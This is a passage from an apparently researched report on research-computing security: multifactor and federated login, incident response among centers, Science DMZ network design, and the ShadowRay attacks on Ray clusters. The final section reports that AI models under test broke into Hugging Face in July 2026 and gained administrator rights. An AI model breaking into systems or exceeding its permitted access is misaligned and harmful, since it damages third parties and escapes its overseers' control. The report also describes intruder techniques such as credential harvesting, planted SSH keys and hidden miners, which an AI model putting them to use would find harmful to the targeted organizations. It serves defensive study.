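Multifactor login is now common at large American centers. TACC requires it for all account holders, and NERSC requires it for all users. Berkeley Lab's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* requires it for the laboratory's own clusters, and NLR, another national laboratory, requires it for the gateway to its machines. Coverage is less even in ACCESS, the program through which American researchers obtain time at many centers. ACCESS's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* lists three providers, including San Diego, that "have already or plan to" introduce it.

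Other German centers moved more slowly than Karlsruhe. The Leibniz center, which had closed in May 2020, made a second factor compulsory on its Linux cluster on 11 July 2023, according to LRZ's *Two-Factor Authentication on the Linux Cluster*. In January 2023, RWTH Aachen was still testing a second factor on a single login node. Users who log in with a key have to enter a code every ten hours at Aachen and every hour at Karlsruhe. MIT Lincoln Laboratory relies on the second factor at each user's home institution instead of running its own, as Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019) describe in *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*.

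There is little evidence that these measures have reduced break-ins. The best comes from the National Institute for Computational Sciences at the University of Tennessee, which opened in 2008 and promoted MFA from the start. In *Improved grid security posture through multi-factor authentication*, Hazlewood, Kovatch and colleagues (2011) report that the institute had never had to disable accounts or systems because of a known compromise through its users' stolen credentials. The report is the center's own, covers only about three years and leaves out any theft that staff did not notice. The institute had no earlier period without MFA for comparison. Aachen escaped the 2020 attacks with passwords and voluntary keys, so a few years without a known break-in at one center are weak evidence that MFA works.

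TACC could better test how much the second factor helped by counting the accounts that intruders actually used in the years before and after making it compulsory. Its 2016 slides list intrusions and failed logins among the numbers it tracks, and it had estimated compromised accounts at 5 percent.

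## Federated login and incident response across many sites

MIT Lincoln Laboratory can leave the second-factor check to its users' home institutions because it accepts federated logins. A researcher logs in through her own university, which confirms her identity to the center. The center never receives her password, so an intruder there cannot record it. But whoever steals her university login may be able to use it at every center that trusts the university.

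### Grid certificates

Physicists could use one credential at many computing centers before most universities offered anything similar. Around 2000 they began building grids, which connect centers in many countries so that a job can run wherever there is room. *IT Security for complex infrastructures* (2026), a set of training slides from EGI CSIRT, describes the login problem as about 12,000 times 170, presumably users times sites. A separate account for every user at every site would have meant about two million logins.

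The grids used certificates instead. A certificate authority checks a researcher's identity once and signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to her. Each center keeps a list of the authorities it trusts and matches the name in the certificate to a local account.

A grid job may run for hours at a site its owner has never visited, and it has to fetch and store data in her name. She should not send her private key with the job, so her computer makes a new key pair and uses her key to sign a certificate for it. This certificate, called a proxy, lets whoever holds the new private key act for her, usually for twelve hours. The job carries the proxy and the new private key, which has no passphrase because nobody is there to type one.

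An intruder with root on a compute node can copy the proxy credentials of every job there and use them at any site that accepts their owners. These proxies reach more sites than a typical SSH key, but they expire within hours. Long jobs need credentials for longer, so their owners often left a proxy that lasted about a week on a server that issued new short ones. An intruder who took over that server could collect the longer-lived proxies.

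### One login through eduGAIN

Certificates were awkward for users, who had to apply for, install and renew them. Web-based federation uses the account a researcher already has. The researcher's university joins a national identity federation, and eduGAIN connects the national federations to one another. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, has run eduGAIN as a service since 27 April 2011, according to GÉANT's *eduGAIN*. At the end of 2025 it had 83 member federations (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026, *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*). Together the federations listed 6,202 identity providers, the organizations whose login servers confirm users' identities, and 3,906 service providers.

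Logins do not pass through eduGAIN. It distributes a signed list of members' addresses and public keys, which lets a service in one country check a signature from a university in another. Research services often put a gateway between themselves and the universities. Specialists call it an IdP/SP proxy, but it has nothing to do with grid proxies. A login through a gateway goes like this:

1. The researcher opens the service's web page and chooses her university. The service sends her browser to the gateway, which sends it on to the university's login server.
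2. The login server checks her password and, at some universities, a one-time code. It records her username, the time, her network address and the gateway's name. It usually does not learn which service she wants.
3. The login server gives her browser a signed statement for the gateway, with an identifier for her and perhaps her name and email address.
4. The gateway checks the signature, looks up its own number for her and signs a new statement for the service, often with a different identifier.
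5. The service checks the gateway's signature and lets her in. It records the identifier it received and what she does.

As a result, no single party has all the information. *eduGAIN security Table Top Exercise (TTX)* (Gabriel, Groep and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample gateway log. One entry lists the time, a network address, the gateway's number for the user (134273), the university's identifier (19382@uni.org), a long scrambled identifier, and the names of the service and the login server. The service, a publisher, has only the scrambled identifier, so it can see that this user is downloading far too much but not who it is. The university knows who the user is but cannot see the downloads. Only the gateway's operator can connect the two, because its log holds both identifiers.

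Supercomputer login nodes use SSH rather than a web page, so at federated centers a researcher typically logs in through a browser first and receives an SSH certificate that lasts a few hours, much like NERSC's one-day keys. GÉANT's login platform supports this method. MyAccessID, a service built on that platform, had almost 19,000 registered users at the end of 2025. The EuroHPC program, which funds Europe's largest shared supercomputers, has chosen MyAccessID for a common login to its machines. Users must show a passport and use multifactor authentication. Kremers and colleagues expected the first phase to start in April 2026.

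### Closing one account, losing one account

In 2011 TeraGrid still closed stolen accounts site by site. *Federated Security Incident Response Policy* (2011), from the CIC, a consortium of American universities, describes the routine. The site that noticed the theft closed the user's account there and told the security teams at the other sites, which did the same. Staff then looked up the user's contact details in a central database and asked the user standard questions about how the theft might have happened. Once the user had a new password or key, every site reopened the account.

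Under federated login, a user's university can block new logins everywhere by suspending one account. RIKEN could not do this in 2026 and had to ask Fugaku's users to revoke their stolen keys at other centers themselves. The university also knows the user and can examine her computer, which a distant center cannot do. But CIC's plan for federated login had every TeraGrid site close its local account for the user as well.

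That was sensible, because suspending an account at the university only stops new logins. Gabriel and colleagues point out that the intruder's virtual machines (simulated computers running in a cloud service) keep running until the service stops them. A token the gateway has already issued also stays valid, and in their scenario nobody can revoke it. An SSH certificate normally works until it expires, and a public key the intruder has added to `authorized_keys` may work for longer.

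Federation also changes which systems are worth attacking. An intruder with root at one center finds no passwords for federated accounts there. A researcher's laptop, where she types her university password, is more useful to him. So is the university's login server, because anyone who controls it can sign a login statement for any of the university's users, including a false claim that the user entered a one-time code. Suspending individual accounts does not stop this. A service can only refuse all logins from the university, which locks out honest users, until the university has rebuilt the server.

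Federated login establishes only who someone is, which limits the damage from a stolen account. Each center still decides whom to admit, and most supercomputers accept only members of approved projects. An intruder with a random student's login can reach library journals but probably not a supercomputer.

There is little public evidence of how often this goes wrong. Hämmerle's *Handling Security Incidents in eduGAIN* describes one of eduGAIN's first major incidents, which began on 17 November 2016 when ORCID, a registry of researchers, sent an email about duplicate identifiers. These could let one person into another's account without any theft. In 2025 eduGAIN's incident team handled 41 tickets, but that number includes software vulnerabilities and questions about contact details. *Incident Response in eduGAIN* (Dussa, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) announced a closed session on real cases,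 including "large‑scale misuse of compromised identities", but participants could not pass on what they heard.

### The warning chain of May 2020

In 2004, staff at the American centers traced the intruder from site to site by hand and warned one another by telephone. Grid operators later set up a reporting hierarchy. A site reported an incident to its grid's security team, which reported it to GRID-SEC, a group with two representatives from each academic grid. GRID-SEC then told the other grids.

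In Europe, the security team of the EGI federation, EGI CSIRT, coordinates the response at member data centers and helps them examine malware. It also runs drills, and *Security operations* (Gabriel, 2022) describes one that involved security teams at 40 sites in 20 countries. The organizers planted a harmless botnet through a research collaboration's job submission system, which a real intruder could also use, and then alerted only two of the affected sites. Earlier drills had shown that contact lists were out of date, reports were poor, replies were slow and staff knew too little about forensics. In later drills, sites replied faster and wrote better reports.

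In April 2019 an intruder got into EGI's wiki through a flaw that had been public for less than three weeks. The wiki shared a server with other services, and the team lost its documentation and email during the response. It moved its notes to a server elsewhere. Gabriel advises teams to agree in advance on several other ways to reach one another.

When the supercomputer intrusions became known in May 2020, the warning reached ARCHER through Cray, the American company that built it, rather than through any of these bodies. According to Davenport, staff at Jülich told Cray's German staff, who told Cray's British staff, who told ARCHER. Cray had good reason to warn its customers and knew whom to call. But a center that had bought its machine from another company could not count on such a call, and the company that assembled Bath's cluster no longer existed.

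Bath heard about ARCHER on the same day because the manager of its cluster also belonged to a working group for the regional machine Isambard. The next afternoon Davenport passed on a message from a mailing list for British HPC staff, describing what looked like a coordinated attack on centers across the country. He writes that the regional centers did not share what they knew, and that universities without a connection to one were much worse off than Bath. Bath waited two days for the names of the planted files.

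Information also got lost or delayed, both within Bath and between Bath and outside organizations. Spam filtering held up the team's report to the national response team for universities. On Friday, the National Cyber Security Centre's advice came through the HPC mailing list, and Davenport forwarded it to the university's IT security manager, who would not otherwise have seen it. The following Monday, the national response team asked for a long list of details, most of which it already had. The university's chief executive heard too late and was, in Davenport's words, "pretty angry".

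EGI's team published its advisory four days after ARCHER closed. The team had experience with such attacks, but EGI had no evidence of attacks on its own data centers, so the team had no authority over the machines that intruders had entered. Federated accounts would have let the centers suspend a user in one place, but the intruders were using SSH keys that researchers had installed themselves at each center.

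### What Sirtfi members promise

A federation can ask its members to agree in advance to help one another. Before Sirtfi, AARC, a European project on logins for research, found that members' entries in a federation's list gave contacts for administration, billing and the helpdesk but had no standard place for a security contact. *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (2022), the second version of the rules, contains sixteen promises. A member that signs up has to:

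- install security patches, look for intrusions and be able to suspend a user, all "in a timely manner"
- keep logs with accurate times
- publish a security contact and answer other members' requests for help
- tell other members when an investigation suggests that an incident involves them

The fourth of these was added in 2022. The first version required members to reply but not to warn others. Under the new rule, a member in Jülich's position would have had to write to ARCHER directly if the rules had covered SSH keys.

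But members assess themselves, and nobody audits them. The rules do not define "timely" or say how long to keep logs, and members do not have to renew the promise. None of the sixteen rules requires multifactor authentication. REFEDS's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that members also do not have to tie every account to an identifiable person. A center can learn from a signature whom to contact and that somebody has promised to answer, but the signature is weak evidence that the university's login server is secure.

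By the end of 2025, 2,026 service providers (52 percent) had signed, but only 1,418 identity providers (23 percent) had. Identity providers are the ones that can suspend a stolen account. (Another count in the same GÉANT report gives 3,577 signatories in all, about 130 more than the sum of these figures.) If universities and services signed independently of each other, both sides would have signed in only about one in eight pairs. The rate for supercomputer users is probably higher, since large research universities have more reason to sign.

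InCommon, the American federation, now requires all its members to sign up to Sirtfi. SAFIRE (2025), the South African federation, has required this of new identity providers since September 2025 and announced that from March 2026 it would stop listing existing ones in eduGAIN if they had not signed up. These rules will increase the number of signatories, but a university that signs up only to stay listed may not change how it handles security.

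### Practicing with an invented intruder

eduGAIN had formed a security team of its own by December 2020. Kouril (2021), in *eduGAIN Security Team*, gives the reasons: federations differed widely in expertise and resources, and one incident could affect many of them. It became a formal CSIRT in 2023. Gabriel (2024), in introductory slides for the tabletop exercise, calls its role "advisory only". Universities and services report incidents to their federation's operator, and the operators report to the team, which can then look for others the intruder may have reached.

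At a conference on 25 March 2024, the team had participants play through an incident pieced together from real cases. They took the parts of a university's login operator, a gateway operator, a cloud computing service, the federations' operators and the user. Everyone in the story had signed Sirtfi, which the organizers joked made it a perfect world. The exercise had six stages:

1. A publisher complains to the gateway about massive downloads by a user it cannot name.
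2. The gateway finds the university's identifier, and the university contacts the user, who denies everything. The university has to decide whom to tell.
3. The university suspends the account. The federations pass the identifier on, and the cloud service finds it in its own logs.
4. The team learns that criminals are selling many of the university's accounts and that its login software is badly out of date. The players now have to assume that the intruder controls the login server.
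5. The players discuss what each of them can do, including whether the university should shut down its login server.
6. Everyone contributes to a final report.

The exercise tests decisions and communication more than technical skill. Its most useful lesson may come from a mistake in the sample logs. The organizers had left out the identifier that one gateway sent to the cloud service, so nobody could trace the user all the way through the logs. They noticed this while preparing the logs but kept the gap because real logs are often incomplete too. For stage 4, they mention the University of Giessen in Germany, where staff and students had to queue for new passwords after an attack in 2019. Elsewhere, Gabriel asks whether Giessen's response was proportionate. Davenport also had to consider proportionality when he decided not to reset 25,000 passwords.

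The team ran a tabletop exercise again in Taiwan in March 2025, and Oldman (2025), in *InCommon Round-Up*, announced InCommon's fourth annual Sirtfi exercise for that November. Later that month the eduGAIN team tested whether federations' security contacts answered email. It asked contacts at 61 federations to follow a link and solve a simple sum. Only 36 replied within a week, the lowest rate so far (eduGAIN, 2025). Earlier tests had response rates of between 75 and 86 percent. The sum was new, and some recipients may have taken the message for phishing. Of the 36 that replied, 35 did so within a day, so slow replies do not explain the low rate. The British federation was among those that did not reply.

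The other 22 federations had not named a contact. eduGAIN had just made one compulsory, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, and *eduGAIN Update* (Vaghetti, 2025) warned that federations without one would face suspension. By the end of the year, 81 of the 83 federations had complied.

These rules cover only part of what happened in 2020. InCommon applies Sirtfi only to incidents that involve federated resources, and a researcher who copies her public key to two centers links them in a way that no federation records. In June 2026, Davenport still listed a "national rethink on emergency comms" among the things Britain needed to do.

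## The Science DMZ: research networks without a perimeter firewall

Most organizations put a firewall at the edge of their network to block any traffic its rules do not allow. The San Diego Supercomputer Center had no firewall when an intruder arrived in 2004. Many research centers still route their largest data transfers around the campus firewall, because it can slow them to a small fraction of the network's speed.

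Engineers call this arrangement a Science DMZ. A DMZ, or demilitarized zone, is a small network between the internet and an organization's internal machines. Eli Dart, an engineer at the Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), coined the term "Science DMZ" in 2009 during a discussion of network performance, according to ESnet's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Berkeley Lab runs ESnet to connect the US Department of Energy's laboratories.

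### Why a few lost packets matter

Most large transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms the packets that arrive and the sender repeats the ones that do not. TCP takes a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. Dart, Rotman and colleagues (2013), in *The Science DMZ*, estimate the most that one connection can carry with the Mathis equation:

rate ≤ (MSS / RTT) × (1 / √p)

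MSS, the maximum segment size, is the most data one packet can carry, commonly 1,460 bytes. RTT, the round-trip time, is how long it takes to send a packet and receive its confirmation. The variable p is the share of packets the network loses.

The square root comes from the way TCP recovers from loss. After a loss, the sender halves the number of packets it keeps in transit, then adds one more per round trip. If it had W packets in transit before the loss, it needs W/2 round trips to get back to W, averaging about 3W/4 packets in each, so it sends about 3W²/8 packets between one loss and the next. Doubling W, and with it the speed, therefore requires cutting the loss rate to a quarter. The equation leaves out a constant close to 1.

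In 2012 a failing part in an ESnet router dropped one packet in 22,000, or 0.0046 percent. The router's own error monitoring did not report this. At that rate 1/√p is about 148, and 1,460 bytes are 11,680 bits, so one connection can carry at most:

- about 1.7 Gbit/s at an RTT of 1 ms, typical of two sites in the same region (11,680 / 0.001 × 148)
- about 22 Mbit/s at 80 ms, typical of opposite coasts of the United States (11,680 / 0.08 × 148)

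The long connection would use 0.2 percent of a 10 Gbit/s line. It could fill the line only if it lost no more than one packet in about 4.7 billion.

Researchers can raise the limit by using larger packets or opening several connections at once. With 9,000-byte packets, which many research networks use, eight connections could together carry about 1 Gbit/s at 80 ms, still only a tenth of the line's capacity. Newer versions of TCP also recover faster than the equation assumes.

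Dart and colleagues name firewalls, along with switches that have too little memory, as two very common causes of packet loss. Many firewalls divide traffic among several slow processors, which works well for an office's thousands of small connections. But a transfer server sends data in bursts at nearly the full speed of its network card, and a single processor may have to handle a whole burst. If the burst overflows the firewall's memory, the firewall drops packets.

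A firewall can also slow a transfer without dropping any packets. At Pennsylvania State University, machines with 1 Gbit/s connections reached only about 50 Mbit/s to a partner institute in Virginia. A firewall setting was altering the field that sets how much data may be in transit, which limited it to 64 kilobytes. With a round-trip time of 10 ms, that limits a transfer to about 52 Mbit/s. When staff turned the setting off, incoming transfers became nearly 5 times faster and outgoing transfers close to 12 times faster. The firewall stayed in place, so this case supports testing firewalls more than removing them.

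### What centers gained

The largest speedup that Dart and colleagues report was at the US weather agency NOAA in Boulder, Colorado. Its researchers had recalculated old weather forecasts at NERSC and wanted to copy the results, about 170 terabytes, to Boulder. A file server behind NOAA's firewall received the data at 1 to 2 megabytes per second, so the whole set would have taken about three to five years. Staff then set up a dedicated transfer machine outside the firewall. It fetched 239.5 gigabytes in just over ten minutes, nearly 200 times as fast, and at that speed the whole set would take five days.

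NERSC and Oak Ridge installed transfer machines in 2009, and many groups' transfers between the two centers became at least 20 times faster. One researcher had waited more than a working day for a single 33-gigabyte file. Afterwards his group moved 40 terabytes in less than three days.

These are before-and-after comparisons. NOAA changed its server, software and network path together, so its comparison can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the firewall. The University of Colorado already had a research network outside its firewall, and a switch caused its packet losses.

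### Inside the enclave

The Science DMZ is a separate network placed as close as possible to the router that connects the site to the outside world. Data passes through few devices, and staff can check all of them when a transfer is slow. Email, payroll and office computers stay behind the campus firewall. In the version that Dart and colleagues draw for a supercomputer center, the offices are behind a firewall, but the supercomputer and its file system are not.

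The machines that send and receive data, called data transfer nodes, run transfer programs and almost nothing else. *Science DMZ* (Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Trusted CI, NSF's cybersecurity center for research, advises staff to leave off even the graphical desktop and print services, since an intruder can attack only what is running.

The router in front of these nodes filters traffic with an access control list, a set of rules about addresses and port numbers. It applies the rules to each packet separately in its forwarding hardware, so the filtering does not usually slow traffic. Argonne National Laboratory's Petrel data store, described in *HACC Cosmological Simulations* (2019), has eight transfer nodes. Its lists admit only the ports used by the Globus transfer service and accept control connections only from Globus's addresses. Abhinit and colleagues remind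 staff to write rules for both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, because a list that covers only one can leave the machine open through the other.

Another machine continually sends test packets to other sites and measures how many arrive. It runs perfSONAR, a set of free measurement tools, one of which found the faulty ESnet router.

### Zeek

An access list does not stop a thief who uses a permitted connection, so research sites also watch their traffic, often with Zeek, a program that Vern Paxson began at Berkeley Lab in 1995 and originally called Bro. Zeek reads a copy of the traffic, so if it falls behind it misses packets but does not slow the transfer. It records the addresses, times and amount of data for each connection. Staff write scripts that look for suspicious patterns and raise an alarm or have the router block an address.

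At Berkeley Lab, which keeps such logs from as far back as the 1990s, Sharma told other users that Bro was one of several tools that detected incidents, but that it always helped solve them. However, a monitor at the edge of the network records only traffic that crosses that edge, so it would have missed the San Diego intruder's use of nfsshell, which stayed inside the center.

Blocking by address works best against people who guess passwords. NCSA reports that its researchers in Illinois set up decoys that imitated more than 65,000 servers and attracted 405 million attack attempts, about 6,000 per decoy. The center's security team then blocked many of the sources at its router. An intruder with a stolen key may need only one attempt, which looks the same as the owner's login.

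Abhinit and colleagues warn that automatic blocking at the router can also do damage, because a false alarm there has wide effects. If a script blocked the address of another center's login node, for example, it would cut off everyone who works from there. They consider it safer to let each server do its own blocking.

Zeek cannot read an encrypted SSH session either, so it does not show what an intruder types after logging in.

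### NERSC's bet on quick response

NERSC went further than most centers by putting its security policy in writing. Mellander and Campbell (2011) explain in *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment* that it had no firewall in front of its large machines because one would be too restrictive and "prohibitive at high-bandwidth". NERSC assumed that intruders would get hold of reusable passwords and keys, and it preferred to find and stop them quickly rather than restrict everyone in advance.

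To keep up with the traffic on its connection, the center split Bro's work across a cluster of machines. It also modified its SSH server so that staff could inspect encrypted sessions, which the server has to decrypt. Intruders alter the same program for the same reason. An intruder who becomes root can replace the center's version with his own, and staff then have to rely on the data the server sent before the replacement.

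The policy relies on noticing a thief who looks like a legitimate user, and open sites with good monitoring have not always done so in time. *Analysis of Credential Stealing Attacks in an Open Networked Environment* examines five years of incidents among 5,000 monitored machines at NCSA. The monitoring gave investigators the records they needed but did not keep the thieves out. NERSC itself apparently came to see quick response as insufficient, since it later added a second login factor and keys that expire after a day, both of which restrict access in advance.

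### The argument over security

Security officers at universities often distrust the design. When managers ask how they can be sure it is secure, Abhinit and colleagues answer that a Science DMZ should have a firewall's basic functions, spread among the router, the servers and the monitoring. It leaves out detailed inspection of each connection, because firewalls that can do this at the speeds of these networks cost more than most research budgets allow.

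Dart and colleagues argue that firewall inspection would add little anyway. When a researcher wants to use a transfer program, the firewall administrator asks which addresses and ports it needs and permits them, and a router can apply the same rule. Singer makes a similar point, that a firewall has to admit valid users and therefore anyone who has stolen their logins.

This reasoning is strongest for a transfer node that runs one or two programs and exchanges data with a few known partners. It is weaker for a login node, where hundreds of people run their own programs and SSH connections may come from anywhere. It also depends on staff reading the logs. Abhinit and colleagues note that Zeek requires specialized expertise, which a small university may not have. A firewall with sensible default rules blocks connections to forgotten services even if nobody reads the logs.

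A thief could also use the fast path. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, 2023), a talk at a European networking conference, describes a user who copied 768 terabytes from Oak Ridge to NERSC in about 39 hours, including a pause for maintenance. At that average speed of 44 Gbit/s, the ten petabytes that the seller claimed to have taken from Tianjin in six months would take three weeks. AI model weights are much smaller, so they would take less time. In May 2026, ESnet (2026) reported moving 176 terabytes from Marseille to San Diego at nearly 80 Gbit/s, which takes about five hours.

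Dart presents the Oak Ridge transfer as routine, which is what researchers want, but a theft of hundreds of terabytes might then look routine too. Staff at a center that sends out petabytes would have to notice an unusual destination or user rather than an unusual amount of data. They would also have to be quick, since a thief can take 600 gigabytes a minute at 80 Gbit/s.

The second weakness is the file system. Transfer nodes often mount the same parallel file system as the cluster, so that data is ready for use as soon as it arrives. Root on a transfer node can then be as damaging as root on a compute node. According to ESnet's FAQ, some sites give transfer nodes full access and others give them read-only access. If the file server, not just the node, enforces the read-only limit, an intruder can't plant a key in someone's home directory, but can still copy private keys. A center could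 avoid this by having its transfer nodes mount only research data areas, not home directories.

An intruder with a researcher's stolen login may not need root, because the approved transfer program gives access to that researcher's data. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) states that transfer nodes have security measures to protect data during transfer. These measures help against eavesdroppers, but not against someone who starts the transfer with a stolen account. TACC has exempted Globus from its second authentication factor, so the fastest way to move data out of TACC may have had a weaker check than the login node, unless the user's home institution required a code.

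### Faster firewalls

The performance argument against firewalls has weakened since 2013. ESnet's *Science DMZ Security* (2025) still recommends router access lists, but it acknowledges that three new firewalls from Cisco, Palo Alto and Fortinet can handle 100 Gbit/s. Its remaining objection is that they can easily cost over $1 million each, which a center could better spend elsewhere.

ESnet engineers and TACC had tested the same three models in November 2024, at a supercomputing conference in Atlanta. Zurawski, Kissel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Mobility Through Modern Security Infrastructure*, sent data from Chicago, 30 ms away, over eight parallel connections. They ran five tests of five minutes for each setup and got these speeds in Gbit/s:

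| Firewall | 1,500-byte packets, IPv4 | 9,000-byte packets, IPv4 | 9,000-byte packets, IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Palo Alto PA-7500 | 83.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Fortinet FortiGate 4801F | 86.0 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Cisco Secure Firewall 4245 | 12.5 (configuration fault) | 65.9 | 34.8 |

Only the Palo Alto firewall was as fast as the open path throughout. The other two were much slower with the large packets that research networks prefer, so ESnet may have conceded too much. But the firewalls ran mostly with default settings, other traffic shared the network, and the team had no time to look for the causes. Zurawski and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and they did not test whether the firewalls would stop an attack.

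Some research sites are now under pressure to give up the design. In *Performant Perimeter Security for HL-LHC*, Dart (2025) told operators of the computing sites for CERN's collider that some of their security departments wanted to move everything behind a firewall. He expected this to slow transfers and raise costs, especially as connections reach 400 Gbit/s. In the slides for *Performant Perimeter Security*, his March 2026 keynote in Taipei, he warned that security teams will try to eliminate Science DMZs, often on the grounds that "the firewall is faster now". He also pointed out that few users complain about slow transfers, so it is hard to show how much a firewall affects them. It is equally hard to count the break-ins that a firewall prevented.

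The University of Michigan's NetBASILISK project aimed to secure the edge of a campus network at four times 100 Gbit/s without obstructing science traffic, according to *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021). New systems still bypass the campus devices, however. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026), for example, describes transfer nodes on a dedicated network that does so. RED-ONION's designers have yet to work out how many users and sites would share the system, and sharing it would require a center to decide who may read whose data.

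### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security model in which each service checks every request itself, wherever on the network it comes from. The lack of a perimeter firewall therefore matters less under this model. In a 2023 talk, Dart called the Science DMZ "inherently Zero Trust compatible" because its filters already sit next to the service they protect. He expected the move to zero trust to affect the transfer programs, which need modern login and permission checks, more than the network.

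His claim is fair for the path between the internet and the transfer node. But in the zero-trust model he describes, the path behind the enforcement point counts as trusted, and at a supercomputing center the shared file system is behind that point. An intruder who controls the transfer node has already passed the check. Applying zero trust there too would require the file server to verify each user's identity itself, as it does in the stricter mode of NFS.

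For programs that use its supercomputers, Oak Ridge has built something closer to the model. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes its Secure Scientific Service Mesh, through which laboratory instruments, automated workflows and AI agents submit jobs and exchange data. The mesh checks identity, permissions and applicable policies for each request, and staff can trace every request afterwards. Permission belongs to a project, so a stolen credential should give access only to that project's work, whereas an ordinary SSH key gives access to the whole account.

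## Attacks on AI computing clusters, 2024 to 2026

Oak Ridge's mesh checks who is behind each job before it runs. Ray, a program that many AI companies use to run jobs on their clusters, was instead designed to run any job that reached it over the network. Intruders used this to mine cryptocurrency on clusters whose owners had left them open to the internet.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others. Starting from one server, they gained administrator rights on its clusters in less than a day.

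### Ray runs jobs without a login

Ray is open-source software, maintained by a company called Anyscale, that spreads a Python program over many machines. Anyscale counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. When a team submits a job, Ray finds free processors for it, much as the scheduler does at a supercomputing center. But researchers have to log in to the center before submitting a job. Ray accepts jobs through its dashboard, a web page for managing the cluster, and anyone who could connect to the dashboard could run commands on the cluster without an account or password.

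In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them but disputed the fifth, a missing check on who submits a job (CVE-2023-48022), which it did not consider a vulnerability or even a bug. "Ray's security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster," the company wrote, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024). It told users to keep untrusted machines away from their clusters. It planned to add authentication in a later release, a change that Oligo notes was complex and might break existing programs.

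Anyscale had a point. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, and many supercomputers also have flat trust behind the login node. But a supercomputing center has administrators who build and watch the boundary, while Ray is simple enough for a Python programmer to set up alone. Oligo found that ready-made setup files on GitHub could put the dashboard on the internet by default, and that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes encouraged users to expose it. (Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a cluster in containers, which keep them partly separate from one another.)

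The dispute also made the flaw harder to detect. Many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one when Oligo checked. A company could therefore scan its software for known flaws and get a clean result even though anyone could use its cluster. Oligo named the flaw ShadowRay for this reason.

### The first campaign

Oligo, which sells security software, reported in March 2024 that intruders had broken into hundreds of Ray clusters with thousands of servers, by its own count. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but the evidence for the September start is weak. It comes from public records of when an address involved in the attack began accepting connections. The first cryptocurrency miner Oligo found dates from 21 February 2024, so the break-ins may have begun later than September.

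Most of the clusters Oligo identified had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. A reverse shell is a connection that the compromised machine opens to the intruder, who types commands through it. One miner's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool.

Oligo valued the machines that the intruders might have controlled at almost a billion dollars, based on rental prices. Amazon charged up to $858,480 a year for one machine with graphics processors, and at that price a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate does not measure the victims' losses or the intruders' income. In the earlier mining cases, the intruders earned a small fraction of what the victims lost.

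The intruders also collected credentials. Job records on the compromised machines show that the intruders read the password hash file several times. The machines held private SSH keys, passwords for production databases, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. With a Hugging Face token, an intruder could replace a company's published model with an altered one, which other machines would then download.

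The intruders therefore did not need the first of the four steps, getting a login. Often they did not need the second either, because many of the clusters ran Ray as root. They did carry out the third step, credential harvesting. Oligo explains how they could have used the stolen credentials elsewhere but describes no case in which they did.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 other intruders were using the same flaw, and this time they spread from node to node within a cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's account of this second campaign, think it may have begun in September 2024. The intruders' script got a list of all the working nodes from Ray and submitted a job to each one. In 2004 the San Diego intruder needed an administrator's account and a trusting management host just to attempt something similar, and he failed.

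The intruders then used the compromised clusters to search the internet for other open dashboards, and sent their programs to any cluster that responded. They needed no stolen credentials, so they could skip the third step and still spread from one organization to the next. The Morris worm of 1988, by contrast, looked for trusted machines in its victims' files.

The intruders copied the root password of a company's production database from the settings of a Ray job. They also added their own key to root's `authorized_keys` file, so closing the dashboard would not have locked them out.

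To avoid notice, the miners used about 60 percent of a cluster's processors and ran under names that resembled Linux components. On one cluster, the Ray dashboard reported no use of the graphics processors while a process occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. Administrators who relied on Ray's figures would have missed the miner, but a tool that reads the load from the hardware might have caught it. Several groups were competing for the same clusters, and the scripts shut down rivals' miners and blocked their mining pools.

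Closing the intruders' accounts had little effect. Every 15 minutes, infected machines checked a page on GitLab, a code-sharing site, for new instructions. GitLab removed the page on 5 November, and by 10 November the intruders had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account there within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz think, plausibly, that a language model wrote parts of the scripts, because the code contained long explanatory comments of a kind that people seldom write in malware.

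Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, compared with a few thousand in 2024. A caption in the same article calls the growth tenfold, which would put the 2024 number at about 20,000. The 230,000 figure counts servers that anyone could reach, including decoys that researchers had set up, but some news readers could easily mistake it for the number of victims.

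The largest compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, datasets and models. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would unpack to petabytes, but that would take a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to one, far above normal for such files, so the real amount was probably much smaller. Some machines also held the weights of models that companies had trained for themselves. The intruders could have copied them, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not show that they did.

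By then, Anyscale had released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, no version of Ray had yet removed the flaw, so an owner could install every update and remain exposed.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from beginning to end. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of its kind.

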